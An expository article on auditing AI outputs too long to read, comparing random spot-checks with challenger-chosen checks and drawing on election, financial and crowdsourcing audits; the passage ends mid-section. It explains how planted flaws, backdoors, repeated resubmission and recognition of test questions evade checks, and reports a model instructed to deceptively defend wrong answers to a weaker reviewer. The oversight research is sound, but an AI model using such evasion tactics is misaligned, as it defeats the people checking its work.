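# Random spot-checks and opponent-chosen challenges for auditing long AI answers

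## Finding one flaw in an answer too long to read

Auditing by sample means judging a large body of work from a small part of it. Election officials and factory inspectors have done this for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) now creates the same need, because a language model can produce a program, proof or research report far longer than the person responsible for it has time to read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of such output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too hard for an expert to follow.

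The judge is the trusted but limited party, human or machine, that has to accept or reject the answer. When the answer is too long to read in full, the judge can either inspect randomly chosen parts or let an opponent of the answer say where to look. The two methods differ most when the answer contains a single, fatal error, such as one invalid step in a proof or one malicious line that opens a back door in a program.

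Suppose an answer has 400 segments, one of them flawed, and a judge has time to inspect 20. A segment is the smallest part the judge inspects at once, such as a claim, a proof step or a block of code. The flaw is planted, meaning that somebody put it there on purpose, and it makes the whole answer wrong. In a random spot-check, the judge inspects segments drawn at random. In a chosen challenge, the judge inspects the segment picked by a challenger, a person or model rewarded for exposing a flaw.

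### Fixing the answer before anyone picks

Both methods require the author to commit to every segment before any are picked. Otherwise, an author who knows which 20 segments the judge will read can keep those free of errors and put the flaw elsewhere, or wait for a challenge and fix the challenged segment so that the challenge looks unfounded.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, design a protocol for this step. The owner of a private dataset first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every item. A public source of random numbers, which neither the owner nor the auditor controls, then emits the value that selects the sample. The fingerprints prevent the owner from swapping items later, but not from committing several times in secret and showing only the most favorable draw. With 1,000 items, ten of them bad,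 and a sample of 10%, a single draw misses every bad item with probability 0.35. With five secret attempts, the probability that at least one draw misses them all is 0.88. A developer who may resubmit an AI answer until a draw finds no flaws can avoid detection in the same way.

Poorly timed checks can also weaken a single audit. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) verifies a claimed training run of a neural network by re-running a few randomly drawn stretches of it. If the verifier reveals a fixed number of draws one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, a cheat can count them and, after the last one, fake the rest of the run without risk.

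### What random checks catch

Let the answer have N segments, and let the judge draw k of them without replacement, so that no segment comes up twice. There are C(N, k) possible samples, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N, and all are equally likely. If one segment is flawed, the samples that miss it are those drawn entirely from the other N − 1, and there are C(N − 1, k) of these. The chance of a miss is therefore C(N − 1, k)/C(N, k), which simplifies to (N − k)/N, and the chance of drawing the flaw is

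k/N.

In the example that is 20/400, or 5%. The author's cunning makes no difference to it, because a uniform draw favours no hiding place.

With m flawed segments the same count gives a chance of drawing at least one of

1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k).

Twenty random checks on 400 segments have a 40% chance of hitting at least one flawed segment when ten are flawed, and a 94% chance when fifty are. So the method works fairly well against widespread error but is nearly useless against a single flaw. To have a 95% chance of finding a single flaw, the judge must inspect 380 of the 400 segments.

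The same arithmetic applies to election audits. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives n(1 − exp(−3/b)) as the approximate sample size for 95% confidence of finding at least one of b bad objects among n. For b = 1 and n = 400, this again comes to 380. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, also use 400 objects in their running example, but ten are bad, so 103 checks suffice. Finding a single flaw takes more draws with replacement, because some draws repeat segments the judge has already seen. Their rule of thumb for this case, 3n/b, gives 1,200 draws for one flaw in 400 segments.

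Random checks find election fraud more easily than flaws in proofs and programs, because changing an election's outcome rarely takes just one corrupt precinct, whereas one planted flaw is enough to invalidate a proof. Aslam and colleagues assume that an adversary corrupts as few objects as necessary. Given their assumptions about how many votes a fraudster would dare to change in one precinct, overturning a 1% margin across 400 precincts takes about ten corrupt precincts. They say explicitly that determining whether any fraud occurred at all would require testing everything.

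A single flaw also gets harder to find with random checks as the answer gets longer, because the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the number of segments. With one bad segment in 4,000, 20 checks have a 0.5% chance of finding it. Length barely matters when a fixed share of the segments is bad. If that share is 2.5%, 20 checks find at least one bad segment about 40% of the time, whether the answer has 400 segments or 4,000.

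Nguyen and colleagues report that ten random draws caught every training run in which half the work was fake, but missed 2–4% of those in which 30% was fake and 31–49% of those in which 10% was. They calculate that a cheat who tampers with only one stretch of a run, for instance to plant a backdoor, has a 1.5% to 12% chance of being caught, depending on the run.

### What a challenger adds

A challenger replaces the draw with a search. The judge now inspects one segment, and catching the flaw takes two successes. The challenger has to name the flawed segment, which happens with the location probability q, and the judge has to see the flaw when looking at it, which happens with the recognition probability r. The chance of detection is

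q × r.

Because r already presupposes that the judge has the flawed segment in view, the product needs no further assumption of independence.

Random checks need recognition as well. The figures above set r to 1, as Aslam and colleagues do when they assume a test that always returns the right verdict. Karamuk and colleagues are careful to say that the chance of selecting a bad item is a chance of detection only if the reviewer identifies the defect (or if the audit counts an item that the owner fails to produce as a failure). With an imperfect judge, random checks catch a single flaw with probability

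(k/N) × r.

Both products contain r, so it cancels when we compare them. One chosen challenge beats k random checks exactly when q exceeds k/N. In the example, that means the challenger must find the flaw more than 5% of the time.

To beat 20 random checks of a 400-segment answer, a challenger making a single pick must name the flawed segment more than 5% of the time, which is a low bar but not a trivial one. A random guess succeeds 0.25% of the time. Twenty guesses include the flaw 5% of the time, the same as 20 random checks, so at an equal number of inspections an opponent helps only if it knows something about where the flaw is. A challenger whose single pick is right 5% of the time (q = 5%) is twenty times better than chance and still only ties with the 20 checks, but the judge reads one segment instead of 20. If q is 50% and the judge recognizes the flaw 90% of the time when shown it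 (r = 90%), one inspection catches the flaw 45% of the time. The judge would need 200 random checks to match that.

The cancellation assumes that the judge is equally likely to recognize the flaw under both methods, which may not be true. A challenger usually explains what is wrong, which may help the judge see it, but the author may reply and confuse the judge. If r differs between the two methods, the comparison must use the full products rather than q and k/N alone.

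The judge sets k/N, the probability that a random spot-check finds the flaw, by deciding how much to read, and it is the same for every author. Nobody can set q, the probability that the challenger picks the flawed part. It depends on the particular challenger and author, so somebody has to measure it. An author who knows the challenger's habits can lower q by planting the flaw where that challenger seldom looks. In an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither side can locate, q falls towards the probability of finding the flaw by guessing.

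Neither method can catch the flaw with a probability higher than r. A judge with r = 90% who inspects all 400 segments still misses the flaw one time in ten. *Theoria* (2026) tested a language model, GPT-5.5, as the judge on 95 proofs with one planted error each. It caught 94.7% of the errors when it judged the proof step by step, and 83.2% when it gave one verdict on the whole. Since the model saw the entire proof both times, the misses are failures of recognition. Most of the gap came from hidden premises, of which the step-by-step procedure caught 90.6% and the overall reading 62.5%, so r depends on the kind of flaw as well as on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a miss of this sort in their own data. One draw landed on the stretch where honest training stopped and fakery began, but the stretch passed because it was mostly genuine and the tolerance on that run was loose.

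### False alarms

A judge can also err in the other direction and reject a sound segment. Let f be the chance of such a false alarm on one segment, and let the judge reject the whole answer as soon as one segment fails. A sound answer survives one check with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent it survives k checks with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance of rejecting a sound answer is

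1 − (1 − f)^k.

For a judge who wrongly rejects one sound segment in a hundred, the example works out as follows.

| Method | Segments inspected | Chance of catching the one flaw (r = 100%) | Chance of rejecting a sound answer (f = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | 20 | 5% | 18% |
| Random checks | 380 | 95% | 98% |
| Challenge by a guesser | 1 | 0.25% | 1% |
| Challenge with q = 50% | 1 | 50% | 1% |

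The 380 checks that make detection likely also lead the judge to reject nearly every sound answer. To reject only 5% of sound answers, the judge could raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 7,400 segments. Even the 20-check audit rejects a sound answer 18% of the time and an answer with one flaw about 22% of the time, so a rejection is almost no evidence of a flaw.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove a more general version for a person who checks a language model's claim piece by piece. If enough evidence can accumulate within the person's budget, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model responds adequately and that the person checks correctly. The rounds need not be independent. The result also accounts for a second source of false alarms, since a model defending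 a true claim may cite the wrong record and fail a check it should have passed.

A chosen challenge has the great advantage here of keeping k at 1, but the 1% in the table probably understates its false-alarm rate. Because the challenger earns its reward by exposing a flaw, it will name something even when the answer is sound. A clever challenger will name the sound segment that looks most like a mistake, and the judge's false-alarm rate on that segment may be well above average.

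### Debate, and what to ask of each method

The best-known proposal for using a challenger to check AI output is AI debate, in which two models argue and a weaker judge decides who wins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe it as a zero-sum game whose usefulness depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. When an answer is too long to show in full, the debaters still commit to it at the start, then reveal only small parts. In one example, a debater attacks a proof thousands of pages long by naming a lemma on page 1729 as the first mistake, and the argument narrows from there to an inference simple enough for a person to check. Evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but brought weaker language models no comparable gain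 in most settings. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

Whether the setting is an audit, a debate or a proof, four questions settle which formula applies and what numbers go into it.

1. Who picks the segment? A fair draw guarantees k/N. An opponent offers q, with no guarantee attached.
2. Can the picker locate the flaw? If not, q is no better than chance, and the judge might as well draw.
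3. Does the flaw leave traces elsewhere? If it does, m is larger than one and random checks improve quickly. Some encodings spread a flaw deliberately: in the blockchain design of *LazyLedger* (2019), 15 samples from 4,096 shares of encoded data give a 99% guarantee that the data is available.
4. Does the judge recognise the flaw when looking at it, and how often does the judge see one that is not there? These are r and f, and no method of picking segments makes up for a judge who fails on both.

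## Audit sampling of accounts and of an AI-made schedule

Financial auditors work under written standards that provide for both random selection and selection by judgment. An auditor who samples a company's ledger checks whether errors are common or large enough to mislead the people who rely on the accounts. The auditor can therefore accept some wrong entries, unlike a judge looking for one planted flaw.

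### Discovery sampling

In discovery sampling, the auditor names an error rate p that would be unacceptable and asks how many items to draw so that, if errors were that common, at least one would very probably turn up. In a large population each draw comes up clean with probability 1 − p, so n draws all come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of seeing an error requires

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

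Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

The right-hand side is 58.4 for an error rate of 5%, so the auditor draws 59 items. For an error rate of 1%, it is 298.1, so the auditor draws 299.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, uses nearly the same number in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. In one example, an auditor tests whether staff follow a control, such as a rule that somebody must approve each payment, and can tolerate deviations in 5% of cases. If 60 items show no deviation, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. By the formula, that risk is at most 4.6%. According to the standard, the number of items in an account has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the account is very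 small.

Because the sample needed to detect a given error rate hardly grows with the size of the ledger, auditors can check large accounts with small samples. For the same reason, a clean sample reveals little about a single bad entry. If an auditor samples 299 entries from a ledger of 10,000 and finds none bad, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, that 100 or more entries in the ledger are bad. But a sample of 299 comes up clean 97% of the time when exactly one entry is bad, and 100% of the time when none is, so the result hardly distinguishes the two cases. To find that one entry with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to examine 9,500 entries, the same share as in the 400-segment answer.

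Auditors also use samples to estimate the total amount of error, and a single bad entry can make this estimate unreliable too. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor takes every twentieth item from a population of 1,000, finds $3,000 of overstatement in those 50 items and projects $60,000 for the whole population. If the whole $60,000 were in one false entry, the sample would miss it 19 times out of 20, and the auditor would project zero error. The other time, the auditor would project $1.2 million. The average projection is correct, but no single audit comes close to it. The edition of the international sampling standard, ISA 530, issued by the UK's accounting regulator, the FRC, calls such an item an anomaly, which it defines as a misstatement that is demonstrably not representative of the misstatements in the population. A planted flaw in an otherwise sound proof is an anomaly in this sense.

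The PCAOB separates the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from nonsampling risk, which includes failures of recognition (a low r), as when an auditor examines a faulty document but does not notice the misstatement. The PCAOB holds that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be reasonable for invoices, but it's a bold assumption for proof steps. The standard also warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal an omitted item, so an auditor looking for unrecorded debts has to sample from a different source, such as later payments. A judge who samples the steps of a proof has the same difficulty with a missing step.

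### Items the auditor picks

Under AS 2315, the auditor individually examines any item for which sampling risk is unacceptable, for example because an error in it could by itself exceed the tolerable misstatement, the largest error in the account that the auditor can accept. The auditor then samples from the remaining items. The auditor also uses knowledge of which accounts are more likely to contain errors, and the standard describes sampling as especially useful where the auditor has no such knowledge.

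Some sampling methods fall between full examination and a uniform draw by favouring large items. Stratification divides the population into groups of similar items and samples each separately. An appendix to ISA 530, quoted in the Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, notes that auditors often group items by monetary value so that more of their effort goes to the larger ones. The same appendix, which also appears in IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), covers value-weighted selection, in which the auditor in effect draws individual dollars (or euros) and examines the entry each one belongs to.

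Suppose an account of $1 million has 10,000 entries, one of which is a fictitious $50,000 sale. A uniform random sample of 59 entries has a 0.6% chance of including that sale. A random sample of 59 dollars has a 95% chance, because the sale makes up 5% of the account. If the auditor instead picks every 20,000th dollar from a random starting point and checks the entries containing those 50 dollars, any entry of $20,000 or more is certain to be checked. A false entry of $2,000 has only a 10% chance of being checked, but it overstates the account by a twenty-fifth as much as the $50,000 sale.

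Money weighting therefore catches a single bad entry, provided that the entry's recorded size reflects the harm it does. Proof steps and lines of code have no recorded amount to weight by. A judge could still weight them by apparent risk, which may work well against honest mistakes but backfires against someone who plants a flaw and can guess the weights. The probabilities of picking each of N segments in a single draw add up to one, so unless they are all equal, at least one segment has a probability below 1/N, and that person will put the flaw there.

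### Precincts the losing candidate picks

Illinois election law provides for both random checks and checks chosen by an interested opponent. Under *10 ILCS 5/24B-15*, the State Board of Elections draws 5% of precincts at random after election day, each with an equal chance, and local officials count their ballots again. Under *10 ILCS 5/22-9.1*, a losing candidate who received at least 95% as many votes as a winner can petition for a count in up to 25% of the precincts. The candidate chooses the precincts and pays $50 for each.

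If one of a jurisdiction's 400 precincts is corrupt, the random recount of 20 precincts has a 5% chance of including it. The candidate may also pay $5,000 to choose 100 precincts for a recount. Choosing them at random would give a 25% chance of including the corrupt one, and a candidate with local knowledge should do better.

The two procedures also differ in what they can detect. The random recount covers only the ballots that officials originally counted and doesn't check whether those ballots were valid. The candidate's petition also opens ballot applications and voter affidavits to examination, so it can expose ineligible votes that even a perfect recount would include. Neither count can by itself change the declared result. The candidate's count serves as discovery, letting the candidate see the evidence before deciding whether to contest the election formally. The election-security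 group Verified Voting notes that the Illinois statutes don't specify whether the random check can lead to a full recount.

Election experts have recommended such a mix more generally. Audit principles hosted on the American Statistical Association's website (2008) support adding a limited number of targeted samples, which candidates or parties may select. The accompanying *Best Practices* suggest targeting places with serious election-day problems or results that differ from past voting patterns. They also cite a 2008 Minnesota law under which a candidate who requests a recount pays for it and gets the money back if it overturns the result, which discourages idle challenges.

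Some election audits have no fixed sample size. Verified Voting's *Coordinating Audits and Recounts to Strengthen Election Verification* (2022) contrasts fixed-size audits with risk-limiting audits, in which officials examine ballots until they have strong evidence that the outcome is right, or else correct it with a full manual recount. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc apply a similar stopping rule to a person checking a language model's work.

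### Gathering evidence about a schedule

In Zhang and colleagues' running example, a language model draws up a conference timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer breaks this claim into J requirements before any discussion with the model. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. Ten sessions have 10 availability requirements and two more for each of the 45 pairs of sessions, so J = 100. Counted this way, J is the square of the number of sessions, so a schedule of 14 sessions has 196 requirements.

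In each round, the organizer picks one of the J requirements uniformly at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so the organizer picks a failing one with probability at least 1/J. A persuasive reply from the model makes no difference, because the times in the records still overlap.

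The organizer rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails. Until then, the organizer keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. After each passed check, the organizer divides it by the highest probability that a schedule with a conflict could have passed, here 1 − 1/J. With J = 200, each pass multiplies the value by 200/199, or about 1.005. The organizer accepts the schedule when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the rounds run out first, the organizer rejects the schedule.

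This rule keeps the risk below δ for the same reason that a gambler cannot beat fair odds. The evidence value is like a $1 stake that the organizer keeps betting on the next check passing. If the schedule has a conflict, each check passes with probability at most 1 − 1/J. A pass multiplies the stake by 1/(1 − 1/J) and a failure reduces it to zero, so its expected value after the next check never exceeds its present value. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a stake ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit on reaching $20 would make a profit on average.

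The argument holds even if the model's answers are not independent, as long as each check, given everything that happened before it, has at most the stated probability of passing a false claim. A model gains nothing by studying the organizer's earlier questions, because the schedule and the list are fixed and the next draw is fresh. The organizer may stop at any time, as long as acceptance still requires a value of 20.

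A person reviewing a schedule will also want to follow up on entries that look odd, but questions chosen that way have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix them with random ones. Before each round, the organizer fixes a probability, say 20%, of drawing a random requirement, and otherwise asks whatever the dialogue suggests. The model sees the question but not how the organizer chose it. The round then catches a conflict with probability at least 0.2/J, even if the chosen questions are worthless. However, each pass counts as only a fifth as much evidence as it would if every question were random, even when the question would very likely have exposed a conflict.

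This method takes many draws. With perfect checking, reaching the threshold takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1/J) passes, the discovery-sampling formula with an error rate of one in J. For J = 200, that is 598 draws, about three times the length of the list. An organizer who never drew the same requirement twice would need 190, and reading all 200 would leave no doubt. The table compares these figures with those for J = 100, the size that Zhang and colleagues work out.

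| Procedure, for a 5% risk of accepting a conflict | J = 100 | J = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws without repeats, no mistakes | 95 | 190 |
| Random draws with repeats, no mistakes | 299 | 598 |
| Random draws with repeats, 90% of checks done correctly | 332 | 665 |
| The same, with only one question in five drawn at random | 1,663 | 3,328 |

Zhang and colleagues give the organizer a budget of 20 rounds, so their example fails by a wide margin. They acknowledge that checking all 100 requirements once would settle whether the claim is true if nobody made mistakes.

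Repeated draws do have one use, because they eventually return to a misread entry and give the organizer another chance. An organizer who gets each check right 90% of the time and reads the list once catches a lone conflict 90% of the time, short of the 95% target. Repeated draws help only if the second reading is as likely to be right as the first. An organizer who doesn't realize that two spellings refer to the same speaker, for example, will miss that conflict every time.

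### Mistakes and fatigue

The 90% in the table is what Zhang and colleagues call an execution bound, c. It is the lowest probability that the reviewer carries out a check correctly, regardless of what happened before. It takes the place of the recognition probability and also covers mistakes on sound requirements. A random check catches a conflict with probability at least c/J, so each pass provides correspondingly less evidence.

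False alarms also become a serious problem over hundreds of rounds. If each check is 90% reliable, the guaranteed minimum chance that a sound schedule passes all 332 checks is below one in a trillion. A useful review must be long enough to stop false claims but short enough to let true ones through. In one of the paper's illustrations, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. Reviews of 2 to 11 rounds then keep false acceptances under 10% and false rejections under 20%.

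Fatigue enters mainly as a cap on the number of rounds. To describe how reliability depends on the work itself, the paper proposes

c = f(e, x) × exp(−ℓ/s(x)),

where e is the effort spent on the check, x is the reviewer's expertise, and ℓ is the cognitive load, meaning how much material the reviewer has to read and keep in mind. The function f rises with effort and expertise, and s with expertise. A fixed amount of effort spread over more checks leaves less for each, so splitting a review into parts pays only if the parts are much easier than the whole.

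The paper's favorable example is a product of two 20 × 20 matrices. A reviewer can redo the whole multiplication, with 93.8% reliability under the assumed numbers, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. Alternatively, the reviewer can run Freivalds' test, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Five tests reduce the risk to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time, which meets the targets of at most 5% and at least 90%. Four tests would miss the first target, and six would miss the second.

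Five checks suffice here, compared with hundreds for the schedule, because a single wrong matrix entry shows up in at least half of all possible tests, while a single double booking may violate just one requirement in 200. The advantage over multiplying everything out disappears if the assumed load of the full multiplication is halved, and the paper presents all of these loads as illustrative. It also warns that an average success rate among reviewers would not establish c, which must hold even against a model that answers truthfully but lays out the evidence to confuse them.

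### What the simulations tested

The paper's experiments use a language model as the reviewer and test a looser procedure than the protocol. One model gives an answer with supporting subclaims, and a second accepts it, rejects it or challenges whichever part seems weakest. The second model makes no random draws from a complete list and keeps no evidence value, and it may accept without asking anything. The results show how well a model does when it chooses its own questions. They are not evidence about the 5% guarantee, fatigue or how reliably a person checks an entry, because the experiments didn't follow the protocol and no people took part.

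The results depended heavily on the difficulty of the material. On 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It accepted 67% of the initially correct answers and 15% of the initially wrong ones without revision. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same reviewer accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewer, did better on those questions, accepting 73.5% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that finds the material too difficult may challenge only the parts it partly understands, which would make it less likely to question the flawed part.

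They also instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on each of the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 defenses, or 6%. When Sonnet was also told that its reviewer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18, or 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results are fairly reassuring about the two styles of deception tested, but the theorem covers every possible style.

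### Judges who see one step

Older experiments measured how well people judge one step of an argument in isolation. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of subclaims and quotations supporting the claim, and a second expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Each judge saw only one step and rated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. The experiments were meant to test whether schemes such as debate could work at all. They involved no machine learning, as Evans, one of the researchers, noted at the time.

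The main data set had 49 trees with 207 steps and 1,552 ratings. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the rating rules that worked best, the step-by-step procedure rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A tree had about four steps, so if rejections were independent, judges rejected roughly one sound step in five. Ought chose these rules after seeing the data, and they came close to letting the most skeptical judge decide each step. Overall accuracy was 69% with these rules but fell to 55% with other settings, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought called the method brittle because judges disagreed widely about the same step.

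Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them they had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. In one tree, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics caused the excitement. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert writing the rebuttal could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no passage in the review showed the gap. Ought proposed letting challengers explain their objections in their own words, but had not yet tested the change.

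## Quality control in crowdsourced work

Ought's judges often disagreed about the same step. Companies that buy thousands of small judgments have the same problem and have routine ways of handling it. On a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester splits a large job into tasks that take seconds, such as labeling a sentence, and pays strangers a few cents for each. Reading every answer would take too long, so requesters mix in test questions with known answers, give each task to several workers and take a vote, or have a trusted person redo part of the work.

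### Test questions and votes

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, call test questions the most common of these techniques and describe the default settings of one platform, CrowdFlower. A new worker starts with a page of ten test questions. Every later page has nine real tasks and one test question, which should look like the real tasks. To count as trusted, a worker must answer at least four test questions and get 70% of them right. The software draws the test questions at random from a pool and never shows a worker the same one twice.

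A good test question needs an objective answer, which an expert usually has to supply. The requester also pays workers to answer it without learning anything new about the data. Requesters therefore keep the pool of test questions small. Oleson and colleagues, who set out these requirements in 2011, also worked on generating test questions with a program, which makes a larger pool affordable and thwarts workers who cheat by keeping databases of known questions.

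Because each worker does many tasks, the test results can be combined to estimate that worker's error rate. Someone who guesses at yes/no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the first ten tests right. After thirty more pages, which bring the totals to 270 real tasks and 40 tests, a guesser has only a 0.8% chance of having at least 70% of the tests right. A worker who is right 90% of the time almost always passes.

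An error rate is enough for a requester with thousands of labels, since a few wrong ones usually do little harm. But it doesn't show whether any particular label is correct. If a normally careful worker deliberately mislabels one real task, the test questions cannot catch it, because the software checks answers only on the tests. A random spot-check of the finished work would have a small chance of catching it.

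Voting checks the labels on real tasks. On CrowdFlower, three workers do each real task by default. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. But on a tricky task that only 40% of workers get right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. Expectation maximization (EM) refines voting by giving more weight to workers who seem accurate. It estimates their accuracy from how often they agree with the likely answers, so it can mistake a worker who is right against the majority for an unreliable one. Agreement is also easy to fake. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* points out that students who grade one another can defeat such a check by all reporting the same grade.

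### When checks deter cheating

Random checks can also improve work that nobody checks, because workers don't know where the checks will fall. Let G be what a worker gains by cheating on one task, d the probability of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. Cheating doesn't pay when

d × L > G.

Suppose guessing instead of reading saves the worker time worth 4 cents per task. One task in ten is a test, and a guess at a yes/no question is wrong half the time, so d, the chance of being caught guessing on any given task, is 5%. If each failed test costs the worker $1 in withheld pay, guessing costs an average of 5 cents per task, which is more than it saves. With a penalty of 50 cents, the average cost falls to 2.5 cents, and guessing becomes worthwhile.

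Consequences seem to matter in practice. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* used test questions that workers could recognize as tests. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses raised it further. Feedback and practice probably account for some of the improvement, which can't be due to fear of hidden tests because the tests were visible.

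Spot-checks fail to deter cheating when a single success is worth more than any penalty. A crowd worker can lose little more than an account and some unpaid earnings, say $50 in all. A worker who accepts $500 for one false label therefore comes out $450 ahead even when caught. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the expected loss is $5, so any larger bribe is worth taking. The bribed worker also takes this risk only once, unlike a lazy worker who guesses on every task.

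Whoever plants one flaw in a long answer is in the same position as the bribed worker. In the 400-segment example, 20 random checks catch the flaw 5% of the time, so a penalty must exceed 20 times what the flaw is worth to the person planting it to deter them. For a back door worth $1 million, the penalty must be more than $20 million. Someone who submits one answer and disappears may have nothing to lose.

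### Workers who recognize the tests

Deterrence also requires that workers can't tell tests from real tasks, which is hard to ensure with a small set of test questions. Checco and colleagues model a job with 2,000 real tasks and 100 test questions. At that size, labeling every real task three times takes about 222 workers if each does the opening quiz and three pages of work. Each test question then appears about 29 times, compared with three for each real task. Workers can detect this difference only by pooling their observations.

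Checco and colleagues designed a system that pools the questions workers see and tells each worker which ones are probably tests. According to their model, it recognizes nearly every test question after 50 workers have taken part. It can also recognize some computer-generated tests, because it groups similar questions as well as identical ones. Requesters can make tests harder to recognize by using more of them. When tests make up more than 16% of the questions and workers answer about 30 each, the system recognizes fewer than 20% of tests a quarter of the way through the job.

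Workers with such a system could answer the tests carefully and guess at everything else. Their measured error rate would be very low, but d would fall to zero on the real tasks. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, reports a later experiment in which people using the system spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, so overall quality rose. This is reassuring about people who want to get paid, but much less reassuring about someone who wants one particular wrong answer to get through.

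When spot-checks are drawn after the work is finished, workers can't recognize in advance which items will be checked. But a trusted person has to do the checking, and that person's time is expensive.

### Appeals in peer grading

*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes a University of British Columbia computer science course of about 70 students that combined spot-checks of this kind with appeals. Students wrote a 300-word essay most weeks, and three classmates graded each one anonymously, giving it up to 5 points on each of four criteria. Each essay's grade was the median of the three totals.

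At first, a teaching assistant (TA) also graded every essay and marked every review. Students who reviewed well became independent, so their grades counted and they automatically got full marks for reviewing unless a TA looked. Any essay could be checked at random. A TA who found a poor review could also mark that student's earlier reviews. This raises L, because one careless review puts the marks for all the previous ones at risk.

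Students who thought their grade was unfair could ask a TA to regrade the essay, but they had to explain why in 100 words, a bit of extra work meant to discourage frivolous appeals. Because the grade was the median of three reviews, appealing made sense only if at least two of them were unfair.

Students are in some ways ideal challengers of their own essay grades, because they know the essay closely and have a direct interest in the result. But they have reason to appeal only when the grade is too low. Because nobody complains about a grade that is too high, the system sends every essay graded 80% or more to a TA. If an essay deserves 10 points out of 20, this check would cover a grade of 17 but not a grade of 14, an error that only a random draw is likely to find.

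Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) note in *Mechanical TA 2* that appeals discourage grades that are too low and checks of high grades discourage those that are too high, but neither stops a lazy reviewer from giving every essay an average grade. Enough random checks would stop this, but they would be expensive. In four later runs of the course, with 118 to 194 students writing 11 essays each, three to five TAs checked between 474 and 934 essays per run. They mostly picked essays with suspiciously high grades, large disagreements between reviewers, or reviewers who had not yet become independent.

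The number of appeals per student per course fell from about one to 0.57, or roughly one appeal for every 19 essays. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown attribute much of the decline to a new option for reporting a bad review without appealing. They added the option partly because students have little motive to appeal a review that didn't affect their grade.

Neither study gives the share of appeals that TAs upheld, so we can't calculate how often a student who appeals is right. Wright and colleagues found that independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones. They based this on TA marks from both random checks and appeals, but their records didn't show which reviews were marked in a random check and which on appeal.

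### Workers who argue over a label

An appeal sends the dispute to a trusted grader. Two crowdsourcing systems instead let the workers settle it among themselves, in the hope that one worker with a good argument can overturn a mistaken majority.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. Workers had to decide whether a sentence implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place, following rules that were sometimes counterintuitive. One sentence mentioned the United States and "Bush and his secretary of state". Under the rules, national leaders count as having lived in the country they lead, so the claim that Bush lived in the United States was true. One worker objected that this Bush might have led some other country.

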